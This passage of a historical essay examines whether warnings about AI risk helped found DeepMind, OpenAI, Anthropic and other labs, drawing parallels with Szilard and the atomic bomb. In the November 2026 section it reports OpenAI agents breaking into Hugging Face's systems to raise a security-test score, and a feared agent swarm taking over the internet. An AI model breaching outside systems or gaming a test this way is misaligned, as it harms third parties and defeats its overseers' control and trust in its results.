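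On 8 December, Musk and Altman also exchanged drafts of the launch announcement's opening. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," Musk wrote. In both drafts they promised an AI that would benefit humanity and stay out of the hands of a few, and neither mentioned extinction or loss of control. The announcement published on 11 December did say that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly", but the founders were not using fear to recruit. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to his new staff, he told Musk that the staff were in high spirits and were saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

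The pay gives some idea of what the researchers wanted. OpenAI first offered $175,000 a year plus a small share in YC's start-ups. Just after the launch, it added $100,000 to each salary and asked for a personal promise to ignore counter-offers. Brockman noted that one founding researcher had turned down about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, so money cannot have been that researcher's main reason for joining in 2015. He may have joined for the mission, or to work with colleagues such as Sutskever, one of the most admired young researchers in the field.

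In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. Others at OpenAI later expressed the same worry. In a later email to Musk, quoted in The Tech Emails Files, Sutskever wrote of the fear that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship". It is difficult to tell how much of Musk's worry was concern for humanity and how much was dislike of losing.

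### Musk v. Altman

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later sued the company, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose for profit. The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. Musk testified that his concerns had taken definite shape in 2015, when Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of being a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he told the court (Fortune, 2026).

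Musk said this under oath, but he was a party to the case and was describing events from eleven years earlier. The reported dates of the quarrel also fit his account poorly. The New York Times put it at his birthday party in July 2015, after Altman had proposed the laboratory and Musk had agreed to the plan. Isaacson puts it at the 2013 party, which is early enough for it to have mattered but is not the year Musk gave. Musk had also told CNBC in 2014 that he was watching AI. The quarrel may well have hardened him against Google, but the emails are better evidence of how OpenAI began, and in them Altman makes the first move.

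Brockman also thought about profit. Another Fortune report (2026) quotes his private notes from September 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" This is strong evidence, since he was writing only for himself, but it shows what he was thinking about nearly two years after the founding, once OpenAI looked likely to succeed. In 2015 he was sending out job offers well below the market rate.

Musk contributed $38 million to OpenAI in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). On 18 May 2026 nine jurors took two hours to decide that he had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that the jurors did not rule on the merits. Michigan Public (2026) points out that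 this left open whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the mission they founded OpenAI to pursue.

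## Later laboratories and the authors' second thoughts, 2016–2026

### Anthropic

When OpenAI was five years old, its head of research, Dario Amodei, left with his sister Daniela and several other leading staff to start a competitor. They founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. On 19 November 2026 it became the first company working only on AI to sell shares to the public. It raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026).

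Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he was a biologist looking for treatments for major diseases and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would be the best way to find them, not because of a warning. He saw the dangers soon afterwards, and by 2016 he was working on them. That left him with the "basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all".

Amodei also knew the people giving the warnings. Transformer's review of Yudkowsky's latest book calls him an early acolyte of the effective altruists and the rationalists, two overlapping movements that constantly discussed AI risk. It also says that Greg Brockman of OpenAI was an avid reader of Yudkowsky when young.

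Amodei answered that the danger depends on how developers train a model, what safeguards they add and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A careful company could therefore make its own models safer, and make other companies' models safer too by publishing its methods and setting an example. He thought Anthropic's existence would lower the overall risk.

Anthropic had given a narrower reason in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023. It argued that researchers need the most powerful models to study what goes wrong with them, and that because those models are expensive, a safety laboratory has to be able to build them. Legg had made much the same argument to Yudkowsky in 2008.

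Some early decisions fit the stated motive. Jaan Tallinn, who had learnt of the problem from Yudkowsky's institute, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million. In spring 2022 the company trained its first version of Claude and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. By doing so, it gave up a chance to be first, which is better evidence of sincerity than anything in an essay. The public race still began a few months later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude the following March.

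### Safe Superintelligence and xAI

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said they would build one product, a safe superintelligence, and sell nothing before it, so that commercial pressure would not rush them. They also planned to improve their systems "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". Anyone who thinks that making AI safe takes longer than making it capable, as Legg did in 2008, will doubt that they can do both.

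In March 2023, about two weeks after incorporating xAI in Nevada, Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. In April he said that his own AI would be safe because it would try to understand the universe, and would be unlikely to wipe out humans because they are an interesting part of it. When he launched the company in July, he said that he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic.

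This is the same reasoning as in Altman's 2015 email to Musk, except that Musk now wanted to beat OpenAI as well as Google. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) applies similar reasoning to states. He argues that declining to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers.

Founders who give similar reasons can run very different companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers on six areas of safety practice, using public data and information from the companies. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), while xAI fell from fourth place to seventh with an F (0.65). A founder's fear of AI is evidently a poor guide to how carefully his company will behave. The grades also don't test Amodei's larger claim, since they measure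 each company's practices and not the effect of its existence on everyone else.

### Altman's post about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when the subject was far from respectable, and "was critical in the decision to start openai, etc." He added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

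Altman was thanking Yudkowsky for something Yudkowsky had spent twenty years trying to prevent. The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces the post and reads it as a reply to an exchange from December 2022, in which Yudkowsky had all but blamed Altman and his peers for the coming end of the human race. It adds that Reddit readers were confused about how Altman meant it. An article reposted as *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) says Altman may have been trolling, and reports that Yudkowsky cried alone at night after OpenAI was founded. Transformer's reviewer thinks Altman was "twisting the knife".

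Altman's claim about DeepMind is right as far as the introduction to Peter Thiel goes. His claim that Yudkowsky got people interested must be true of some of them, though Legg's interest came from Kurzweil. The claim that Yudkowsky was critical to OpenAI is harder to accept. Altman was there and ought to know, and in early 2015 he was recommending Bostrom and taking advice from the director of Yudkowsky's institute. But in the email proposing the laboratory, he gave Google as his reason. By 2023 he also had something to gain from the story, because Yudkowsky would be in a weaker position to condemn OpenAI if he had helped to bring it about.

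### "Ambivalence or regret"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that developers cannot reliably control the goals of the systems they train, so a superintelligence made by anything like present methods would kill everybody. In a short account of MIRI's history, they admit that their work had some effects they now regard "with ambivalence or regret". SuperSummary's study guide to the book identifies two of these effects, the introduction of DeepMind's founders to their first major investor and the influence on Altman's decision to start OpenAI.

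The admission about the introduction to Thiel is the stronger evidence, because Yudkowsky made the introduction himself. Only Altman knows what moved him, so on that point Yudkowsky's regret adds little to Altman's post.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, gave the harsher version before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. In a comment under his blog post about the book, he wrote that one could make a case that Yudkowsky had sped up what he feared by drawing the attention of people like Musk and the founders of Google to the idea that AGI might come soon. He called this "one of the greatest ironies of our lifetimes". He was replying to a reader who thought that ten years of early worry had done nothing significant to make AI safe, and that persuading more people would only have brought AI sooner.

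Aaronson also recalled that in 2008 he used to ask Yudkowsky's circle what they wanted him to do if they were right. He still thinks it was a good question. The question may explain part of what happened. Someone who accepted the argument in 2010 could give money to a small institute or try to work on the mathematics of safe AI, and neither would have appealed much to someone good at starting companies. Aaronson thinks the requests are much clearer now, and mentions safety regulation and research.

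Yudkowsky and Soares go much further. They want an international authority to monitor any cluster of more than eight of the best chips of 2024, a ban on publishing research into more efficient AI techniques, and treaties that governments would enforce by bombing data centres if necessary. They make no exception for careful builders. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that they think even Sutskever's company should shut down. By its own account, MIRI began expanding its communications staff in 2024 to reach policymakers and the public, and in 2025 it drafted an international agreement to prevent superintelligence.

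This is hard to read as encouragement to found a laboratory, but an image in the book comes close to explaining why people do. In it, AI companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung is worth five times as much as the one below, from $10 billion to $1.25 trillion. The top rung kills everyone, but nobody knows which rung that is.

The warnings also drew people into AI safety. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, suggests that most people who work in the field probably chose it because of Yudkowsky in one way or another. This gives Yudkowsky little comfort, because he thinks their projects have no chance of preventing the disaster. If he is wrong, the essays that helped start the race also led many people to work that could make it safer.

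### The case for careful builders

The people who founded laboratories out of concern have a reply, which Amodei gives most fully and calls the "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

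This changes the arithmetic of starting a new laboratory. As before, g and o are the chances of disaster if a rival or the careful company wins, s is the careful company's chance of winning, and d is the risk that the hurry adds. Now let b be the amount by which its example lowers the risk from its rivals. The careful company reduces the total risk if

d < s × (g − o) + (1 − s) × b.

With the earlier invented figures (g at 20 per cent, o at 10 per cent and a one in ten chance of winning), the limit on d was 1 percentage point. If the example makes rivals safer by 2 points, the limit rises to 2.8. So for a company that will probably not win, the case depends almost entirely on b.

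There is some evidence that b is more than zero. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to how dangerous its models become. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Both companies might have done this anyway, since outside researchers and governments were pressing for such policies, but the order fits Amodei's account.

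If rivals copy Anthropic's caution, they can presumably copy its loosened commitments too. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Defenders of the change say that a company that stops alone loses ground and barely lowers the risk. *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, describes a "vicious cycle" in which loosened commitments speed up development and the extra speed gives everyone a reason to loosen further.

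Amodei accepts that d is real. He writes that a leading company pulls the others upward more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, though he admits many mistakes. No one has measured b or d, so a reader who believes he is acting in good faith could still conclude that Anthropic has made things worse.

Defenders of the strategy often leave out d. A LessWrong commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) supposes an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if Anthropic goes fast and 60 per cent if somebody else does. On those numbers, Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone. But both figures depend on how fast everyone is going, which Anthropic helps to determine.

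### The dispute of November 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for slower AI development. One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming rapid self-improvement of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's agents had just broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while trying to raise their score on a security test. Altman said OpenAI might have to pace its development.

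Amodei took up the petition's phrase in September. He had thought the pause that Musk signed up to in 2023 made little sense, because the models then were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. He said he changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet.

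Critics pointed out that he had an interest in a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that the concern was genuine but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown benefits whoever is ahead. A few days earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI. Coxon said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. His view is worth more than most outsiders', although he is one employee among thousands.

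On 18 November, the day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using its safety reputation to court investors and staff while weakening its pledges, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists more specific charges from the organisers, who say that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, gave up its pledge to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

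The signers agree about Anthropic but little else. Soares wants nobody to build superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build it as fast as possible. Igor Babuschkin helped found xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, advised it when it started, so some of the criticism comes from people with ties to a competitor that scored far worse. Max Tegmark chairs the institute whose index ranked Anthropic first in July, but the top grade was only a C+, so the ranking doesn't contradict his criticism.

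The record shows that Anthropic dropped its pledge. The charge of "safety branding" is harder to prove because it concerns motive, and a company can profit from a reputation that it also deserves. Amodei would agree that safety attracts staff, since his theory depends on it.

Twelve days later he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment between what the model does and what its makers intend. No incident had prompted the delay, he wrote. He also asked Congress for rules that would bind every leading developer. More than 100 staff were moving to safety work, Constantin reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

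Giving up six weeks is a real sacrifice if, as Amodei says, the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That counts against the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa's earlier claim, in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that a previous call from Anthropic was not genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. But outsiders cannot see the training schedule. One LessWrong reader asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another answered that an insider would expose a sham. Investors were not alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters as reporting that the shares rose about 8 per cent that morning. He also notes that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one, whereas Amodei wants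 the law to require 60 to 90 days.

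## How well the comparison holds

In June 2026 a Bloomberg interviewer asked Dario Amodei whether he saw parallels between himself and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. According to the summary published with *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), he identified with Leo Szilard instead, then argued for checks and balances.

The choice flatters Amodei, since people mostly remember Szilard as the first to see the danger. But Szilard also pressed for the bomb in 1939, and by 1945 he could not stop the government from using it on cities. Writers on AI have drawn very different lessons from him, depending on which part of his life they look at.

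### How people use the story

Alexander (2015) published *Should AI Be Open?* six days after OpenAI launched in December 2015, and opened his case against its plans with Wells's *The World Set Free*. He imagines that the rich and learned of the 1920s take Wells seriously and fear that the first nation with an atomic bomb will rule the world. They pay for their own research and find that a single power could corner the world's uranium, so they look for a bomb that needs none. They discover one that anybody can make from the parts of a Model T Ford, but a mistake in building it would destroy half the planet. They send the instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

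Alexander was criticising OpenAI's promise to spread AI widely so that no one could monopolise it. In his story, the elites correctly see the danger of tyranny, but their remedy greatly increases the danger of accidents. He grants that the argument depends on AI passing from weak to superhuman very quickly and being hard to control. If it improved slowly and did as people told it, openness would make sense. So far models have improved over years, rather than in a month as in his example, which favours OpenAI on that point.

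Near the end he turns to the founders. He knew that many of the people involved had read Bostrom and were deeply worried, and he had hoped that the best researchers would see the stakes and join whoever was being careful. To him the new laboratory looked "more like an act of desperation". His testimony is useful because he was writing at the time about people who had read a warning and started to build what it warned about.

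MIRI had published a study of Szilard two months earlier to find out whether anyone had ever foreseen a dangerous technology years ahead and managed to reduce the risk. Its *New report* (2015) gives the main conclusions of Katja Grace's 72-page study. Szilard predicted correctly that a chain reaction was possible and that it could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. He may have meant his patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention. Grace thinks it did neither, which is a little harsh, since the Admiralty kept it out of print for 13 years. His campaign against publication probably slowed the Germans, but they fell so far behind for other reasons that it may not have mattered.

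Szilard's record is modest for a model of foresight, though AI Impacts still lists his secret patent among its precedents for acting early against a new kind of risk. Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis drew a more drastic lesson. According to the summary of their report in Langosco (2022), *Linkpost*, Szilard and his colleagues failed to influence decisions about the bomb, and the strong form of the conclusion is that only the person who makes a decision can reliably affect it. Someone who believes this and fears AI has a reason to run an AI laboratory. Langosco was not fully convinced by the strong form, but accepted that a would-be adviser needs to understand the institution he is advising.

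Others use Szilard to argue against racing. *Are you really in a race?* argues that he and his friends had no real opponent, because Germany decided against a full bomb project in 1942, and that the main result of their effort was to bring nuclear weapons sooner. German physicists had begun work by 1939, and nobody in New York could have known then what Germany would decide, so the criticism is stronger for the last two years of the war. It fits OpenAI less well, because its rival, Google, certainly existed. The doubtful part of Altman's reasoning was the assumption that Google would have hurried as much without a competitor.

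Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, begins by saying that Szilard and Einstein's letter to Roosevelt precipitated the Manhattan Project. Grace, like Wellerstein, doubts that it did, so AI scientists who hope to move a government with one letter should not expect too much from this example. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, 2026), an opinion piece, takes the Manhattan Project as evidence that "scientists possess considerable influence and agency" and therefore bear a heavy responsibility. Burja and Lerangis drew the opposite conclusion from much the same events.

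These later arguments don't depend on Wells, but one that began as a joke does. In late October 2021, Facebook renamed itself Meta and promised to build a "metaverse", a word from Neal Stephenson's dystopian novel *Snow Crash*. Days later, in November, the comedy writer Alex Blechman posted an imaginary exchange on Twitter. In it, an author says he invented the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale, and a company then announces that it has created the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*.

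The phrase became shorthand for companies that build what a novelist warned against. Two years later, Werdmuller (2023), in *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus*, passed on an apology from the science fiction writer Charles Stross for his part in the rise of Silicon Valley's oligarchs. A month later, the physicist Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, made the point seriously about AI. He compared certain technologies to demons that appear when someone says their true name, and thought early warnings about AI seemed to have inspired "several very power-oriented people" to start the leading AI companies.

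### What the readers got from the warnings

Unlike the company in the joke, Szilard and the founders of the AI laboratories did not get their designs from a novel. The closest a founder came to taking a usable technical idea from a book was when Legg found one about computing power and data in Kurzweil's optimistic forecast. According to *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, Amodei's work at OpenAI later produced a more exact version, the scaling laws that predict how language models improve with more data and computing power.

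Wells and the AI writers both conveyed the stakes, but their readers were in different positions. Szilard read about atomic war, took it for fiction and stopped thinking about it. When he later had a technical idea, he saw from the novel what it might lead to and kept the idea secret. Musk and Altman learnt the stakes first, had no technical idea of their own, and went looking for people who did. Fear can make an inventor cautious with an idea he already has, but a rich man who becomes afraid before anyone has the idea can do little more than pay people to look for it or to work on safety, both of which Musk did in 2015.

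DeepMind's founding fits Szilard's pattern better than OpenAI's does. Hassabis and Legg already wanted to build AGI before they are known to have received any warning about it, and Legg, like Szilard, kept thinking about the danger while he worked. But Szilard responded by trying to keep the idea from spreading, while Legg decided to make the first powerful AGI as safe as he could.

Hope may have motivated the scientists as much as fear did. Wigner later recalled that he, Szilard and Teller expected atomic weapons to force nations to put their armies under a common authority, which would abolish war. He called this hope "almost as strong a spur" as the fear of German bombs. The same idea is the thesis of *The World Set Free*. Wigner need not have got it from Wells, but Szilard had been using Wells's political vocabulary since 1929. Amodei also describes what could follow the danger. In *Inside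 the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), the longer version of the Bloomberg interview, he promises something like another century of medical progress "if we can get through this". A warning that ends in a utopia gives readers a reason to build the dangerous technology.

The two cases differ most in money and introductions. Wells had far more readers than Yudkowsky, but his novel brought Szilard no colleague or investor, even when Szilard sent pages of it to Sir Hugo Hirst as a sort of prospectus. At the Singularity Summit, people who believed in AGI met people with money, and one introduction there led to Thiel's investment in DeepMind.

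Yudkowsky and Soares list that introduction among the effects they regret, but they give a reason to doubt that the warnings themselves inspired many builders. They write that, years before the present companies existed, MIRI's warnings were known as the ones a person had to dismiss to work on building powerful AI. Even if so, a warning could still put off the cautious and leave the field to people confident that they would be the exception.

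### Attention hazards

The harm that critics see here is what Bostrom, in his paper on information hazards, calls an attention hazard. Someone draws attention to an especially potent idea and so increases the risk, even though the idea is already public. Bostrom explains that there are countless ways to do harm, and a person who wants to do it has to find the effective ones. Experts who discuss defences against one particular weapon tell that person where to look.

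Szilard's problem shows how useful such a hint can be. He meant to test all 92 elements for one that would sustain a chain reaction. If only one would work, and he tested them in random order, he would need an average of (92 + 1)/2 = 46.5 tests. If a book had persuaded him to start with uranium, he would have needed one.

Wells's novel does contain such a hint, in the bottle of uranium oxide that Professor Rufus shows his audience. But Szilard put his hopes in beryllium and then in indium, and he would have done better if he had used the novel as a guide. On this evidence, *The World Set Free* was not an attention hazard for Szilard, at least in his search. It may have been one in the looser sense that it kept him thinking of atomic energy as something a person might bring about, but he says it did not.

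Nielsen gives a cleaner example. Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a crude bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it, though he mentioned some of the materials. A physicist named Peter Zimmerman read this and worked out such a design. He knew from Taylor that a simple answer existed, and he knew enough physics to find it. In 1932, Szilard had never worked on the nucleus, and nobody yet knew of a suitable reaction.

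AI risk writing fits Bostrom's definition better than the novel does. The idea was already public, since I. J. Good had described a machine that designs better machines in 1965, and the writers added emphasis. Bostrom's explanation involves an enemy who faces a large search. A founder deciding what to do with his life faces one too, and the writers narrowed it for him, but the people who took the hint mostly wanted to prevent the harm. Emphasis was also not enough to produce a large company. For ten years after 2000 the Singularity Institute told people that AGI mattered more than anything else, and no large company came of it. Companies on that scale were not possible until neural networks worked.

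Another of Bostrom's categories, the signaling hazard, explains why the conference mattered so much. A signaling hazard arises when a subject attracts so many cranks that serious people avoid it for fear of looking like cranks themselves. AGI was such a subject in 2010, so an investor who believed in it had almost nowhere other than the Summit to meet a competent founder. Whether or not the warnings changed anyone's opinions, they had brought the believers together there.

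In 2011, three years before *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that efforts to think about existential risk might do more harm than good, because a person who gets a good idea will be tempted to share it. He added that one likes to believe the study of such risks reduces them on balance. To test that belief, someone would have to weigh the laboratories that the warnings helped to start against the safety research the warnings also started, and no one has found a common scale for doing that.

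### Reasons for doubt

People remember the striking cases. Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard's fame owes a good deal to "the power of a good yarn", and that serious historians put more weight on institutions and on administrators like Vannevar Bush. Robert Cromie, Arthur Train and Karel Čapek also wrote novels about the energy in matter, but nobody tells a similar story about a physicist who read Čapek's *Krakatit*.

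After the war, Szilard himself wrote warnings as fiction. Korenič Tratnik describes *The Mined Cities* (1961), in which America and Russia have scrapped their missiles and kept only a fixed number of bombs, buried under each other's cities, so that a country that destroys one of the other's cities can expect to lose one of its own. In an earlier story, a rich man who thinks science moves too fast slows it down by paying the best scientists to work on fashionable nonsense. Szilard gave Khrushchev a translated excerpt from another story, *The Voice of the Dolphins*. Few people cite these stories as evidence of what fiction can do, because no government mined its cities.

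To find out how often a warning inspires someone to invent the thing it warns about, a historian would need a list of warnings drawn up without looking at what followed, and a list of inventions that nobody had warned about. Nobody seems to have made either list. When Grace asked Wellerstein for other cases of people who foresaw a danger early and did something useful about it, he instead described the many people who predicted "push-button" war with nuclear rockets at the end of the Second World War and did little about it except invest in the technology.

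The witnesses also have interests, as Altman did when he gave Yudkowsky credit for OpenAI. Amodei benefits from being compared to Szilard. In the longer interview he put the chance that civilisation collapses at 10 to 25 per cent and said that Anthropic lowers it more than it raises it, which the head of such a company would have to believe. Expressing regret can also be self-serving. MIRI had a small staff for most of its history, and confessing that it set off the race makes it look more important than it would if the race had been coming anyway. The letters and emails of 1934 and 2015 are therefore better evidence than anything their writers said afterwards.

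### DeepMind and OpenAI without the warnings

Other people were already trying to build AGI when the warnings began to reach investors. Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot, co-founded Numenta in 2005 to build machines modeled on the brain's cortex. Vicarious started in California in 2010, the same year as DeepMind, to match human intelligence, and Thiel's firm backed it too. Neither Numenta nor Vicarious came close to building AGI. The 2012 advance in image recognition came from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto, which was not responding to anyone's warning.

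So DeepMind's ambition did not depend on AI risk writing, and its methods came largely from elsewhere. What it owed to the warnings was an introduction to an investor, worth perhaps two years. How much that moved the whole field depends on how much of the field's progress came from DeepMind. If a laboratory supplies a share w of all progress and starts y years earlier than it otherwise would, it brings the field forward by about

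w × y

years. This holds because without the laboratory the field would have lost that much progress and would then have gone on at the usual speed. If w was a quarter (an invented figure, and probably a generous one for so young a company) and y was 2, the introduction brought AI forward by six months.

OpenAI is the harder case, because without the warnings it might never have started. Altman proposed it because he feared superhuman AI and did not want Google to build it first. If he had only thought AI was a good business, he could have invested in a dozen AI start-ups through Y Combinator. If OpenAI supplied a quarter of the field's progress from its launch in December 2015, and nobody would have replaced it, the field would have moved at three-quarters of the speed without it. Reaching the level of December 2026 would then have taken nearly 15 years (11 / 0.75) instead of 11.

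That is an upper limit for those figures, since others would have done some of OpenAI's work. Ilya Sutskever left Google to help start it, and Amodei joined from Google the following year. If they had stayed, they would have continued their research with more computers than OpenAI could afford. Google's researchers also published the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, in 2017. But Google was slower to release such systems to the public. It announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 and kept it from general release until after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI's absence would therefore probably have delayed the public race, and the money that followed it, more than the research.

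These guesses are much less secure than the equivalent ones about Szilard. In 1939, teams in New York and Paris found the neutrons from fission within weeks of each other, which comes close to testing what happens when one inventor is missing. There is no such test for the AI laboratories, because each has watched the others closely and hired their staff almost since it began. Similar results in two of them are therefore weak evidence of what either would have done alone. It seems fairly safe to say that neither company would have had the same form, founding date or founders' rhetoric without the warnings. It is unclear whether the warnings have brought AGI nearer, or by how much.

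### The other thing Szilard did

Fear also made Szilard secretive, first about his patent and then about fission. AI researchers who had read the warnings have also kept work secret, though mostly later and often for commercial reasons too.

OpenAI began by promising openness, though Sutskever privately expected that not to last. In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. That November, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, a bigger sacrifice for an institute with no product to protect. In February 2019, OpenAI described a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. By August, two young researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had made and released their own copy using about $50,000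 worth of computing, and OpenAI published its own largest version in November.

Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may infer from the secrecy that the idea is valuable. Something similar happened in 1939. Wellerstein told Grace that the failed campaign for secrecy "primed the other physicists" to think about weapons. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 likewise brought the model a lot of publicity. But it also started a discussion among researchers about when to withhold a model, much as Szilard's campaign led to the wartime review of physics papers.

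Secrecy about AI is weaker evidence of fear than Szilard's secrecy was, because a company that hides its methods is also hiding them from competitors, whereas Szilard asked the Admiralty for no money. Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from the public is a better parallel. Amodei said in June 2026 that the company had done this because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software, including 271 new ones in the Firefox browser, and that withholding it had hurt the company commercially. Selected companies did get access, which resembles Szilard's plan for friendly laboratories to exchange manuscripts.

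In the same interview, Amodei said that the trustworthy companies should agree on a standard, and that once most of the industry keeps to it, the rest will have little choice but to follow. In March 1939 most of Szilard's field supported his plan to keep results secret, but Joliot alone was enough to end it, because one published result informs everybody. Amodei's standards are sturdier in one respect, since a company that skips its safety tests does not undo anyone else's. But if Alexander was right that the level of danger depends on the most careless builder, it will not be enough for most companies to comply.
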